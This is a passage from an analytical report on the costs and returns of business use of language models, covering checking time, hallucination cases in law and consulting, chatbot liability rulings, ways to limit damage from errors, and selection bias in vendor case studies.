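The accuracy figures are the weakest inputs. They come from six sets of mostly multiple-choice tests of 71 models, many of them now obsolete. The three API deployments correspond to Grok-3, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or early 2025, although the prices date from September 2026. The tests also differ so much in difficulty that the ranking means little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90% and the more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 36%, because they were given different tests. For the same reason, the scores can't support the paper's finding that price and accuracy are unrelated.

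The finding that price has little effect on the return is more robust. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, the technology cost of the best API deployment would rise from 2% of labour costs to about 6%. If such a model were right 98% of the time, the centre would have about 17% left to cover adoption, slightly more than with the older model. But nobody can infer that accuracy from multiple-choice scores, because in an investigation the analyst has to decide what to look for.

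The simulation probably also counts some errors twice. Casoria and colleagues base the 25% time saving on studies of security analysts who used AI, including a randomised trial. Those analysts presumably spent time dealing with some wrong answers, so the measured saving already accounts for part of the time lost to errors. The formula then applies the 25% only to right answers and deducts time for errors again. If 25% were the overall saving, the best API deployment would save 25% of labour rather than 17%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) admits making the same mistake in an earlier measure of time saved.

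The researchers estimated the minutes per alert and the mix of severities from their own experience, and senior practitioners reviewed the estimates. Errors in them would matter little for the API deployments, whose technology costs are small, but could reverse the result for self-hosting. If each alert took analysts twice as long, the accurate self-hosted model would cost 10% of labour and leave 3% for adoption.

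Other assumptions in the calculation also make self-hosting look worse. It uses on-demand prices of $8 an hour per processor and leaves out standard techniques for serving many requests at once, so the paper calls its estimate an upper bound. The choice of model matters even more. Falcon-180B, which represents accurate self-hosted models, needs five processors, while Qwen-2-7B, also on the paper's list, has the same 88% score and would fit on one. By the same formula, Qwen-2-7B would cost 4% of labour and leave 9% for adoption.

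Stating adoption costs as a percentage of labour hides a problem for small teams. For the simulated centre, 10% of labour is about $530,000 over three years, which could pay for a serious project. But the median organisation, according to the paper, receives only about 100 alerts a day. For that organisation, 10% would be $53,000, and few companies could connect a model to their security systems for so little.

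Casoria and colleagues present the simulation as a first demonstration and plan to test it on data from a working centre. Until then, the formula is more useful than the results, because a company can enter its own figures in it.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The speed ratio is not a fixed property of a model, because employees choose how carefully to check. Lijo treats checking as a search. If the average time needed to find an error is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and 15 minutes finds 95%. Each extra minute finds fewer, so a sensible employee stops when another minute of checking would prevent less than a minute's worth of damage:

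**checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* ÷ (*c* − *R*)**

Here *κ* is the average time to find an error, *q* is the share of drafts that contain one, *c* is the time lost if an error gets through and *R* is the time to repair one that the employee finds. The threshold *q*† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, *κ* is five minutes, *R* is ten minutes and *c* is ten hours, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

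| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | None | 0.1% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that until the model is good enough to use unchecked, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, because employees check less. Making errors easier to find improves both speed and accuracy. The exact pattern depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search, and it weakens or disappears under different ones.

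A company that wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below its threshold. To be 95% confident of a rate below 0.85%, it would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. This is practical for claims summaries, which an insurer produces by the thousand, but impossible for a report that a company writes once a year.

Another model could do the checking, but this can cost more than it saves. In one of Lijo's experiments, having a small Claude model draft financial briefs and a larger one review them cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through, so the review didn't improve accuracy. A reviewing model can also check too little if it is given the wrong error rate. When Lijo planted errors in 30% of the drafts but told the reviewing model that the rate was 3%, it usually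 checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. With the true rate, it let no errors through. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but a company that sets up such a pipeline should be careful about what it tells the reviewer.

### How long checking takes in practice

The most detailed figures for professional work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing legal or financial documents. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than an expert would, but graders preferred it to the expert's work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each GPT-5 version and redoes the task whenever that version isn't better than an expert's, the work goes only 1.12 times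 as fast as without the model.

These figures fit the formula of Casoria and colleagues. Generating and reviewing the work takes 28% of the expert's time, whether or not the result is usable, so *η*, *β* and the break-even accuracy are all 0.28. GPT-5's accuracy of 39% is above that, which gives a saving of 11%. The older GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 12.5%, made the work slower.

The calculation understates the time GPT-5 saves, because work can be good enough without being better than an expert's. When other experts rated a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often called them acceptable but subpar, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of the losing deliverables needed redoing, the speed-up would be roughly 2.2 times. Newer models should need less rework. But while review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model that answered instantly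 could not make the process more than 3.7 times as fast. Ordinary work may take less time to review, since the graders were comparing several versions. Companies also often review human work.

Programmers using an early version of GitHub's Copilot spent a similar share of their time on checking. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions. That version proposed code for a person to accept or reject. Agents now write whole programs, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

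Office workers report a heavier burden. In a survey by Glean, which sells workplace AI software, workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week (*Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week*, 2026). The 6,000 respondents also said they spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools context, supervising them and fixing their mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *Botsitting* (2026). SmarterArticles subtracts the second figure from the first and concludes that about six in ten of the saved hours disappear. That is right only if respondents had not already deducted this work from the 11 hours, and some may have. People are also poor at estimating how much time a tool saves them. The survey is better evidence that supervising AI takes a lot of time than of how much saving remains.

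Many people check AI output only sometimes, or not at all. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. These findings are compatible, since someone who checks most answers may still have relied on one without checking it.

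When the person using the model doesn't check its output, somebody else often has to redo the work. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* cites research by BetterUp and Stanford in which about 40% of American workers had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks professional but has little substance. Each instance took a colleague around two hours to fix. The sender's time sheet shows a saving, but the repair takes up time in another department. A company that measures *η* and *β* by timing only the person who uses the model will therefore set both too low.

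People checking summaries can also miss errors. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. They caught 36.7% of the wrong answers when working alone and 20.6% with an AI assistant, although their overall scores hardly changed because the assistant helped them recognise right answers. Handlers know their own claims better than these participants knew the test questions, but if they caught only 36.7% of 5,000 wrong summaries, more than 3,000 would get through, and the insurer would lose money even at $50 an error.

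### The generative AI cost equation

Managers who don't know their *η* or *β* can start with a simpler test. Ramakrishnan, a professor of the practice at MIT Sloan, proposes a "generative AI cost equation" in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs*. Romero (2026), in *Generative AI Cost Equation*, writes it as an inequality:

**cost of using AI + cost of adapting it + cost of detecting and fixing errors < cost of the manual process**

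A company applies the calculation to one task at a time. MIT Sloan's *How to find the right business use cases for generative AI* uses the example of a university professor, whose job one occupational database divides into 25 tasks. A model can help prepare course materials or grade work, but is little use for leading a classroom discussion. Errors that reviewers miss add to the cost. Ramakrishnan advises companies to repeat the calculation from time to time as models improve.

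For the claims team, the three costs on the left are the $10,000 in model charges, the $100,000 for adoption, and the handlers' time spent checking and correcting summaries. The equation improves on the formula of Casoria and colleagues in one way, by treating adaptation as something a company buys to make the model more accurate. Casoria and colleagues assume that spending more on adoption has no effect on performance, since they found no data on the relationship. But a company that spends more on preparing its documents or training its staff would probably expect fewer errors.

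The equation is less helpful when the estimates are uncertain, because it compares single values. Before a pilot, managers usually know least about how long it takes to detect errors. They can measure this during the pilot by timing a few dozen tasks with and without the model and recording how long each correction takes.

### Which tasks are cheap to check

Checking takes the least effort when a computer can do it. A programmer who asks for a bug fix can run the program's tests in seconds, or have an agent run them. If *η* were 0.3 and *β* were 0.1, the break-even accuracy would be only 12.5%. This may partly explain why, in Bain's survey, pilots in software development had reached production more often than those in any other kind of work. But tests catch only the faults they were written to catch, and somebody still has to check that the code is secure and that other programmers can maintain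 it.

Drafts are easy to check for a different reason. An employee who asks for a letter to a customer already knows what it should say, so they can spot a wrong sentence as they read and fix it without starting again. Mistakes also do little harm in some kinds of writing. MIT Sloan names advertising copy and product descriptions as tasks with some room for error. The advantage of easy checking shrinks as documents get longer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how easily software can check them. It places standard reports among the routine tasks that a person still has to review, so human effort grows with the amount of text.

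Open-ended advice is much harder to check. A manager who asks whether the company should enter a new market can verify the answer only by researching competitors, costs and regulations, which is most of the original job. Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion piece by a cognitive engineer, compares the model to a fast intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

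The manager may also discover a mistake only after the company has acted on the advice. With an *η* of 0.95 and a *β* of 0.9, the model would have to be right about 95% of the time to break even, and the manager would have no quick way to tell whether it was. The same model can still be useful for suggesting questions or risks, since the manager can reject a poor suggestion in a few seconds.

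## Errors that go unnoticed, and the uses companies hold back

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies. It expects the chatbot to answer 100,000 questions a year and save $4 on each, or $400,000 in total. In a pilot, staff check 1,000 answers and find only trivial mistakes. But one answer in 50,000 wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers floods, the customer's house then floods, and the insurer has to pay $300,000. This will happen twice a year on average and cost $600,000, more than the chatbot saves. The pilot had only a 2% chance of including such an answer.

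A longer pilot would hardly help. To be 95% confident that these answers are rarer than one in 50,000, staff would have to check about 150,000 answers without finding one, and that is more than a year's worth. A company can measure how often common errors occur, but it usually has to limit the damage from rare and expensive ones instead.

### Four properties of an error

An error's frequency is how often it happens, its severity is how much harm it does, and its detectability is the chance that somebody notices it before the harm is done. It also matters who is harmed, because a company may never hear about a mistake that harms only its customers.

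| What the model does | Who could notice a mistake in time | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a file for a claims handler | The handler, who has the file | The insurer |
| Drafts a letter for the handler to send | The handler, before sending it | The insurer, or the customer if the handler misses it |
| Tells a customer what the policy covers | Probably nobody until the customer claims | The customer |
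| Refuses a claim | The customer, if they know the policy well | The customer |

If a chatbot wrongly tells 100 people that they can't have a refund, most will believe it. The company keeps their money and records their enquiries as closed without a call to staff, so the mistake makes the chatbot look better in the company's own figures.

### How some well-known errors came to light

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but a page linked from its answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt learned of the rule from Air Canada's staff and spent months asking for a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal,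 which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and was willing to pursue a few hundred dollars. Other customers may have received the same answer and given up.

The case is weak evidence about language models, because the chatbot may well have been following a script. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The case is more useful as a guide to who is responsible for a chatbot's errors.

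Invented citations in court filings are easier to count. Damien Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and does not think the total is large, all things considered. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain.

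The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two American lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Some later penalties have been heavier. In June 2026, an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert quoted by Law Times (2026). In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026).

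The falling count is good news, but it includes only errors that somebody found. A real case with a false description is harder to spot than an invented one. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

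Courts are also unusually good at finding mistakes, because each side pays somebody to look for them in the other's work. A consultant's report has no opposing side to check it. In July 2025, the Australian government published a review by Deloitte of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The review cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, alerted the media. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said that the substance of the review still stood, so the refund does not show how much of the work was wrong.

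KPMG's case is especially relevant because its report was about companies' use of AI. The firm published it in October 2025 and withdrew it in 2026, after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators told the *Financial Times* that its claims about them were untrue or misleading. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* credits the discovery to GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five of the 45 citations accurately point to real sources, and that about half of the claims with citations appear to be false or misattributed. One claim about a Japanese railway's AI agents seems to rest on a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. GPTZero benefits from such findings, but it lists each citation and explains its assessment, so readers can check them.

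Nobody has estimated the cost of KPMG's mistake. The direct cost may be small, but the firm relies on its reputation for checking things to sell its advice. KPMG said its guidelines already required people to validate content and verify sources, so a written policy evidently doesn't ensure that anyone does the checking.

### Who is legally responsible

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, which weakens the position of companies that rely on small print telling customers to verify the answers. The decision leaves open whether a clear contract term would have helped, because Air Canada mentioned its terms but did not produce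 them.

The Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but a German appeal court in Hamm reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had given its two managing directors specialist titles that they did not hold. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, notes that the clinic's website had advertised specialist qualifications for some of its other doctors but never for the directors. The clinic argued that the chatbot was a third party, but the court rejected that defence and ordered the clinic to stop making the false claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats this rejection, together with the Canadian decision, as a sign that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to fixed text. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale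 Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded in June that the judgment was not final and that the clinic could appeal.

A model's developer can be liable too if it publishes the answers itself. The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly responsible for false statements about companies in the AI summaries shown alongside its search results. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, notes that the reasoning could extend to every AI answer service if the decision stands. By the same logic, an insurer that puts a vendor's model on its own website would be the publisher of the model's answers.

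Britain's Competition and Markets Authority takes the same view of agents. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), covers agents that answer queries or process refunds, among other uses. As the law firm Ashurst explains, a business is responsible for what an agent does just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is. The guidance also advises businesses to check agents regularly and correct them quickly, especially where they deal with many people or with vulnerable customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

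### Contracts, insurance and regulated work

A company that has to compensate a customer can rarely recover much from the vendor. Under their standard business terms in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised accurate output, and both capped most damages at about the fees paid over the previous year. If the insurer's chatbot costs five cents an answer, a year's fees are $5,000, while compensation for one flooded house is $300,000. Both vendors offered to defend customers against some copyright claims, but that wouldn't help with a wrong answer about flood cover. A very large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

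Ordinary liability insurance may not cover the loss either. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Some specialist cover exists, such as a policy that the start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, which pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the outset. But it probably doesn't protect a company against an error rate that it knew about when it bought the policy.

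Companies in regulated industries have further reasons to be careful. American lenders must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, so giving a plausible but invented reason could itself break the law. European data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects. Software intended to diagnose or treat patients generally has to meet the rules for medical devices, while a tool that drafts appointment letters usually does not. A hospital can therefore start using a model for letters much sooner than for diagnoses, even if the model is good at both.

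In law, the main response has been to require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. It also cites research in which specialist legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% despite using retrieval, so lawyers who buy these tools still need to check the output. Lawyers can still use models under such rules, but the checking reduces the time they save.

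From January 1, 2027, California will require companies with revenue above $500 million to put a customer through to a member of staff within 15 minutes or arrange to phone back later. Each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) also reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This gives Zendesk a reason to reduce visible failures. But a customer who leaves satisfied with a wrong answer never reaches a human, so Zendesk presumably still charges for that conversation.

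### How companies limit the damage

Companies can limit the harm from an error without knowing exactly how often it occurs. The usual approach is to start with uses where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and to add permissions gradually:

- Employees use the model before customers do. A claims handler who knows the policy may spot a false statement about flood cover that a customer would believe.
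- The model drafts before it decides. A wrong sentence in an unsent letter costs a few seconds, but a wrong refusal may leave a family without a home.
- An agent can read records before it can change them. If it misreads a policy, one answer is wrong, but if it overwrites the policy, later answers will be wrong too.
- A person approves consequential steps, such as payments, refusals and changes to a contract.

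Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears when the approver has hundreds of cases to get through, but a limit on the amount at stake doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Allianz's Project Nemo has both, since a person approves each payment and no claim exceeds A$500. If Allianz ever removed the approver, it would make sense to start with payments and keep a person for refusals. A wrong payment would cost Allianz at most A$500 and its auditors could find it later, whereas a wrong refusal would cost the customer money and could go unnoticed if the customer didn't complain.

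Indirect evidence suggests that most companies keep people closely involved in their agents' work. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed stopped for a person within ten steps, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Neither result proves that fear of errors is the reason, because some tasks take fewer than ten steps. The survey also dates from 2025, and newer models can work alone for longer.

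### Comparing models with human staff

Employees make mistakes too, and a company that demands perfection from a model may keep a worse process. The human error rate is the right comparison when people and the model do the same task, make similar mistakes and face the same checks. For example, if staff send 4% of letters to the wrong department and a model sends 2%, and the departments return them in the same way, the model is better. Few companies know their human error rate, but they can measure it by having reviewers check a mixture of human and model work without knowing which is which.

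Comparing average error rates is misleading when a model makes the same mistake with every customer. Suppose 100 employees each advise 500 customers a year, and each employee independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the refund rule. On average, 500 of the 50,000 customers will get wrong advice. A chatbot with a 1% chance of getting the rule wrong for everybody has the same average. But with the employees, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong and almost no chance that more than five are. With the chatbot, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets wrong advice and a 1% chance that all 50,000 customers do.

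An employee who has misunderstood the rule will contradict colleagues, which helps to expose the mistake. The chatbot would give every customer the same wrong answer. But once somebody finds the mistake, the company can correct it for everyone at once instead of retraining employees one by one.

Another difficulty is that companies designed their checks for human mistakes. A law firm partner who reviews a junior's memo looks for weak arguments and missed precedents, and has had little reason to check whether the cited cases exist. A fair test would compare the whole process, including review, with and without the model, and record the worst errors separately from the average.

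### Whether hallucination is the main barrier

Shoham (2025), in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, argued that few companies' generative AI projects reach production mainly because models are unreliable by nature and errors cost companies too much. Shoham, a cofounder of the AI company AI21 Labs, cited an AWS study in which only 6% of such projects had reached production. Shoham expected systems that combine models with search, calculators and ordinary software to make mass deployment possible in 2025.

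Insurers put privacy, compliance and skills first among the barriers in EIOPA's survey, and privacy and security came ahead of accuracy in S&P Global's. This suggests that errors are not the main barrier, but the categories overlap. A bank that fears a chatbot will misstate the terms of a loan might well choose "regulatory compliance".

Many companies keep models away from customers, but fear of errors does not seem to have stopped companies in general from using them in customer service. In Bain's survey, customer-service pilots had reached production about as often as pilots in the most successful kinds of office work. Customer service also accounted for a fast-growing share of AI spending among Ramp's customers in 2026, though some of that money may pay for tools that only staff see.

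Even a model that never made mistakes would need a connection to the claims system, permission to read customers' files and staff who knew how to use it. Lacking any of these can stop a project before anyone measures the model's error rate. Unreliability better explains why companies that have deployed models still restrict what the models may do without a person's approval.

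## What vendor case studies report and leave out

Vendors' websites describe many companies that report large gains from language models. *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations* (Renner and Chaban, 2024) is a list of Google's customers, last updated in April 2026. Most of the figures on such pages may well be accurate. But vendors choose which customers to write about, so the figures are better evidence of what a company can achieve than of what a typical company does achieve.

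### Four kinds of vendor evidence

A vendor case study is an account of one named customer, which the vendor publishes to promote its product. Vendors also commission economic studies, in which a consultancy estimates the return on a product. They run surveys and publish research on their own records of how customers use the product. These four kinds of evidence differ in who chooses the subjects, supplies the numbers and approves the text, though people often cite them as if they were the same.

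| Kind of evidence | Who chooses the subjects | Who supplies the numbers | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case study | The vendor | Usually the customer | The vendor, normally with the customer's consent |
| Commissioned economic study | The vendor names customers to interview | The customers, plus the consultancy's assumptions | The consultancy, after comments from the vendor |
| Vendor survey | The vendor or a polling firm it hires | The respondents, often from memory | The vendor |
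| Research on usage data | The researchers, from among the vendor's customers | The vendor's own records | Researchers whom the vendor employs or pays |

Both the vendor and the customer want a case study to make the project look good. The vendor wants sales, and the manager who bought the product wants to justify the decision. They can make the results look flattering without lying, by choosing which figures to publish.

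### Eleven case studies

A small sample from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft shows what vendor case studies usually contain. OpenAI's *STADLER reshapes knowledge work at a 230-year-old company* (2026) is about a maker of waste-sorting plants. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) covers Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain. The two Anthropic studies, *Athena Intelligence compresses weeks of enterprise knowledge work into hours with Claude* and *Zapier builds an AI-first remote culture with Claude for Enterprise* (as summarised by CaseStudies.com), are about software companies.

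Three of the case studies come from Google Cloud. *SIGNAL IDUNA* describes a German insurer, *FletcherTech builds AI foundation for data-driven accuracy and operational efficiency* covers the technology division of Fletcher Building, and *Stratagem streamlines complex retail life cycles with Gemini Enterprise* covers a consultancy for retailers. The other three customers are Microsoft's. Microsoft profiles the staffing company Allegis Group, includes England's National Health Service (NHS) in a collection of customer results, and describes the Argentine bank Banco Ciudad in a review of its own year (Microsoft, 2025).

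The table shows what information accompanies each headline result, because people quote the headline result. It has no column for full cost because none of the eleven results includes that figure.

| Customer | Task | Result claimed | Baseline | Comparison group | Period | Error rate | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STADLER | "Common knowledge tasks" | 30–40% less time | None | None | Not given | None | Over 85% use it daily |
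| Intercom | Answering customers' phone calls | 53% of calls resolved without a person | None | None | Not given | None | In live use |
| Lowe's | Advising shoppers and store staff | Shoppers' conversion rate more than doubles | None | Shoppers who don't use it (implied) | Since March 2025 | None | In every store |
| Athena Intelligence | Analysts' work of many steps | In production in 4–8 weeks | "Industry standard" of 6–12 months | None | 4–8 weeks | None | Not given |
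| Zapier | None named | 89% of staff use it | Use a year earlier | None | One year | None | Use up tenfold |
| SIGNAL IDUNA | Routing customers' messages | 40% lower error rate | None | None | Not given | Relative change only | 80% use the product weekly |
| FletcherTech | Answering employees' questions | 2,500 hours saved | None | None | Three months | None | Not given |
| Stratagem | Handling retailers' customer calls | 30% more calls deflected | None | None | Not given | None | Not given |
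| Allegis Group | Calculating paid leave | Cases closed in 13 hours | 31 hours | None | Not given | No errors in 877 | Fully automated |
| NHS | Administration | 43 minutes saved a day | None | None | A trial | None | Extending to 505,000 staff |
| Banco Ciudad | None named | 2,400 hours freed a year | None | None | One year | None | Grew from a pilot |

The sample is not random, so it illustrates common gaps but does not represent all case studies. State of AI's *Anthropic Enterprise Case Studies (2025–2026)*, a separate, anonymous review of Anthropic's accounts of nine organisations, found some of the same gaps, with no control group or independent verification in any account. It also concluded that each account documents real results in one limited process, not across a whole organisation.

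Allegis's result is the most informative. Analysts used to spend up to 30 minutes working out how much paid leave somebody had built up, and an agent now does it from the contract. Allegis reports that the agent saves analysts 8.5 hours a week, which is about a fifth of one job, or roughly $18,000 a year at $40 an hour. That could still be a good investment, since Allegis built the agent with Microsoft's ready-made tools. Allegis also reports no errors in 877 calculations. If somebody checked them all, the true error rate is probably below about 0.3%. The fall in turnaround time from 31 hours to 13 must come mostly from less waiting, because the calculation never took more than half an hour.

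Simple arithmetic also helps with the less detailed accounts. FletcherTech's 2,500 hours came from 31,778 answers, or 4.7 minutes an answer. Nobody timed that many searches, so the total probably rests on an estimate of how long employees would otherwise have spent looking. Banco Ciudad's 2,400 hours are little more than one full-time employee works in a year, yet Microsoft reports projected savings of $75,000 a month. If the savings came only from those hours, each hour would be worth $375, so most of the money must come from something else or from a larger deployment that had not yet happened.

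The gains at SIGNAL IDUNA and Stratagem are percentages of unknown starting figures. A 40% lower error rate could mean that SIGNAL IDUNA now misdirects 6% of messages instead of 10%, or 0.3% instead of 0.5%. A "deflected" call never reaches an employee, so Stratagem's figure also includes customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

Only the Lowe's case study compares people who use the tool with people who don't, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. A shopper who asks which drill bit to use on tile is closer to buying one than somebody who is browsing. The shopper and staff versions of the tool together get nearly a million questions a month. Shop assistants ask hundreds of thousands a week, which suggests that few shoppers use it. The Next Web's *Accenture deploys Microsoft 365 Copilot to all 743,000 employees* (2026) reports a similar result from Avanade, a technology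 consultancy, where salespeople who used an AI tool generated 43% more sales opportunities than colleagues who didn't. That may be because keen salespeople are quicker to try new tools.

OpenAI also reports that Intercom's customers together save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It puts the cost of a conversation with a human agent at $5 to $20 and says that Intercom's chatbot resolves millions of queries a month. Two million queries a month at $5 each would come to $120 million a year. But this treats every resolved query as one that a person would otherwise have answered, and OpenAI does not mention deducting what customers pay for the chatbot.

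The NHS result comes from a trial with more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations. UC Today's *Microsoft’s Copilot Rollout Yields 480% ROI and 96% Adoption* relays a projection that Copilot could save up to 400,000 hours a month. For that, 30,000 people would each have to save 43 minutes on about 19 days a month, or nearly every working day. The NHS's decision to extend the tool to 505,000 people shows that it was satisfied with the trial, but not that the next 475,000 people will save as much time as the first 30,000.

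The most prominent figure in several of these accounts is how many employees use the product. OpenAI's *Zenken boosts a lean sales team with ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), for example, reports weekly use above 90% at a Japanese marketing and recruitment company. Such figures measure only individual use. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) acknowledges that vendors measured the first phase of business AI by deployments, licences and hours saved, and argues for looking at how work changes. But it opens by announcing that Microsoft has sold 30 million Copilot seats.

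### Missing use cases

People who complain that use cases are missing from vendors' accounts may mean any of three things:

- **Unnamed tasks:** the account reports a benefit but doesn't name a specific task.
- **Missing failures:** the vendor doesn't publish deployments that failed or that customers withdrew.
- **Missing kinds of work:** a whole type of work never appears, whether or not companies use models for it.

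The case studies of STADLER, Zapier and Banco Ciudad don't name the tasks involved. Unless readers know which tasks OpenAI means by "common knowledge tasks", they can't check the reported saving or reproduce it at their own company. The customer may not know which tasks they were either. ZenML's *Enterprise AI Adoption Journey* (2023) summarises the experience of Credal, which sells AI software to large companies, and lists finding valuable use cases and quantifying their value among customers' main difficulties.

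None of the eleven cases is a failure, although S&P Global found in late 2024 that the average organisation dropped 46% of its proofs of concept. A company can also select among its own results. Microsoft's *Meet Our Leaders* presents results from Microsoft's own use of Copilot, including 9.4% higher revenue per salesperson "for one business group". Without the results for the other groups, a reader can't tell whether 9.4% is typical or the best of several. The same page lists a 5% cut in some legal spending that Microsoft only expected.

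It is harder to tell why some kinds of work are missing from the case studies. Four of the eleven cases involve contact with customers, where companies already count and time calls. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, American firms most often report using AI in sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT. None of the eleven cases reports a result for strategy, probably because nobody can count better strategic decisions. Production and distribution are also almost absent from the sample, but the Census data show that few firms use AI for that work at all. One exception among Microsoft's customer results is a maintenance assistant at Rockwell, which reports 33% less downtime in Singapore.

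None of the headline results comes from letting a model make a decision that could seriously harm someone, such as refusing an insurance claim. This fits the caution companies show elsewhere, but the sample is small enough that it could be chance.

### How selection raises the average

Suppose many insurers install the same claims summariser and measure its effect on productivity accurately. The true effects are normally distributed, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The vendor publishes only results above 20%, which is one standard deviation above the average.

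About 16 in 100 insurers pass that threshold. The average effect among them is:

**5% + 15 × (0.242 ÷ 0.159) ≈ 28%**

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve at one standard deviation above the average, and 0.159 is the share of results above that point. Every published figure is true, but the published average is more than five times the average across all the insurers. The vendor's website includes none of the 37 in 100 insurers that became less productive.

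The published average is also surprisingly insensitive to how well the product works:

| True average effect | Insurers made less productive | Results published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 in 100 | 9 in 100 | 27% |
| 5% | 37 in 100 | 16 in 100 | 28% |
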